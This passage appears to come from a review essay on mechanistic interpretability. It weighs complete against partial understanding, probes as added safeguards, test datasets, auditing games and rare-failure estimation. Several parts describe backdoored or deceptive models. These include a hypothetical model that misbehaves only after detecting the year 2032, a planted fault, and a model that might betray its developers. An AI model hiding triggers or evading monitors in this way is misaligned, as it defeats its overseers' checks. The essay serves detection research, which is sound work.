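A fairer comparison would use one measure, such as how much of a model's performance remains when a program written from people's explanations replaces the model. Researchers can do very well by that measure on modular addition. For a frontier model, the result would presumably be close to zero, much closer to Hilton's figure than to Cammarata's.

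### Complete maps and useful tools

Researchers who want complete understanding are mostly concerned with failures that nobody has seen. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his hope that interpretability will reliably catch any problematic behaviour, so that researchers don't have to "get lucky". A tool that finds only some problems gives little reassurance if the model is capable enough to avoid the places where people look. On this view, partial understanding is mainly valuable as progress towards complete understanding.

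*Returning to ARC*, an announcement by ARC's executive director, describes a similar aim but a different kind of explanation. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and use them to detect and address misalignment (aims that conflict with what people intended). People need not be able to read these explanations, as long as a computer can use them to flag when the model produces an output for an unusual reason. The announcement calls this "an ambitious bet", but if it works, the limits of human memory would matter much less.

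One argument for partial tools is that complete understanding may be impossible. At an event in October 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he didn't believe people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. He hoped instead that the process an AI uses to reach its answers could be divided into interpretable parts. Dan Balsam of Goodfire, interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, expects that no single tool will work for every part of a model. He considers MLP blocks fairly tractable already, but thinks attention and the residual stream will need their own methods.

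People who favour partial tools judge them by what they add to other safeguards. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal probe misses 40%. If the two fail independently, adding the probe cuts the share missed from 20% to 8%, even though the probe explains very little about the models. Nanda takes this practical approach, and he called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

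Those who want complete understanding can reply that the two safeguards may not fail independently. If the same unfamiliar situation causes both to fail, combining them could still miss nearly 20% of dangerous models. Which side is right therefore depends partly on the kind of danger. A probe is well suited to finding ordinary jailbreaks among a company's millions of conversations, but much less suited to showing that a model won't betray its developers the first time it has a real opportunity.

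The two aims can also support each other. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes using solved interpretability to turn down the parts of a model involved in cheating or deceiving, and to supervise the model in real time. Developers could start doing some of this with incomplete knowledge, and their mistakes would help them learn what they had misunderstood about the model.

### The texts behind the reading

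Even a complete set of labels would describe only how neurons behave on the texts researchers used to write the labels. testingthewaters argues that this makes the choice of texts crucial to Goodfire's claims.

Large samples don't remove this problem. If a neuron's label has no exceptions in 10 billion independent, randomly chosen tokens, a researcher can be 95% confident that exceptions occur on fewer than three tokens in 10 billion, but only in text of the same kind. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its rate of bad behaviour could be zero in every test before then and very high afterwards.

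*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* lists kinds of text that would make better tests than ordinary documents:

- invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- the special instructions that developers write for their models
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

Words redefined within a prompt may be the hardest case for neuron labels. A prompt can define "blue" to mean "dangerous" and then use it that way for ten pages. A neuron labelled "the colour blue" might fire throughout, and the label would mislead a researcher who didn't know how the model had stored the new definition.

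The post also proposes comparing an explanation with what someone could learn by reading the prompt. If a feature for French is active and a researcher predicts that the model will answer in French, the prediction may be correct but useless, because the prompt was in French. An explanation is worth more if it predicts something that a careful reader of the prompt would miss.

Researchers can go beyond the texts they started with by having agents write new ones, as Goodfire did. The weights also apply to every input, so an argument based on them could cover situations nobody has sampled. Error terms in circuit tracing might serve as a warning. Goodfire trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, and if the errors are unusually large on a new kind of prompt, the model is probably doing something the features don't describe. But small errors wouldn't prove that the features' labels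 still apply, because the model could be using a familiar feature for a new purpose.

### Experiments that would separate the two sides

Olah's "auditing game" directly tests whether people can find a problem from a model's internals. One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must then identify the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the mistakes. In this example, the dog and cat neurons might look normal on their own, because the fault appears only when both are active.

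A harder version would use faults that nobody planted. One group would get a new model's weights and a collection of ordinary text, and write down where and how they expect the model to fail. A second group would predict failures by talking to the model, without seeing its internals. A third group would test both sets of predictions on new prompts. If the first group correctly predicted serious failures that the second missed, that would be strong evidence that understanding the parts can amount to understanding the model. Gao and colleagues made one such prediction about nested lists, but in a tiny model built to be easy to interpret.

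Researchers can also test Nanda's objection on pairs of neurons. They could choose pairs that never fire together in a large corpus, use the labels and weights to predict what would happen if both fired, and then check by setting both to high values in the model. Accurate predictions would suggest that combinations are easier to understand than he fears. The experiment would need to include larger groups too, because a method that works for pairs might fail for ten neurons at once.

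Cammarata claims that understanding compounds, and this is easy to turn into an experiment. A team could label 20% of a network, use those labels and the weights to predict what a held-out set of neurons responds to, and then repeat this with 50% and 90% labelled. If he is right, accuracy should rise as more of the network is labelled. If it stays flat, the labels aren't constraining each other much.

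Researchers could try to estimate the probability of very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a billion prompts would almost certainly not appear in a million tests, but it would occur about once a day in a service that handles a billion prompts a day. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods which examine a model's internals are more promising for this than tests of behaviour alone, and describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers. These models are small enough to run billions of times, so researchers can find the true rate and compare it with the estimate.

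One such method extrapolates from ordinary runs. Suppose the score for some rare output is on average 10 below the highest score, with a standard deviation of 2. If the differences follow a bell curve, we can estimate that the rare output will score highest about three times in ten million runs, without ever having seen it happen. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton found that methods of this kind did better than plain sampling, but worse than methods that search for inputs likely to cause the output. The bell curve would also fail on Hilton's model with a trigger set for 2032, because its ordinary scores may show no sign of what the date will trigger. Estimating that risk correctly before 2032 would require finding the mechanism that checks the date.
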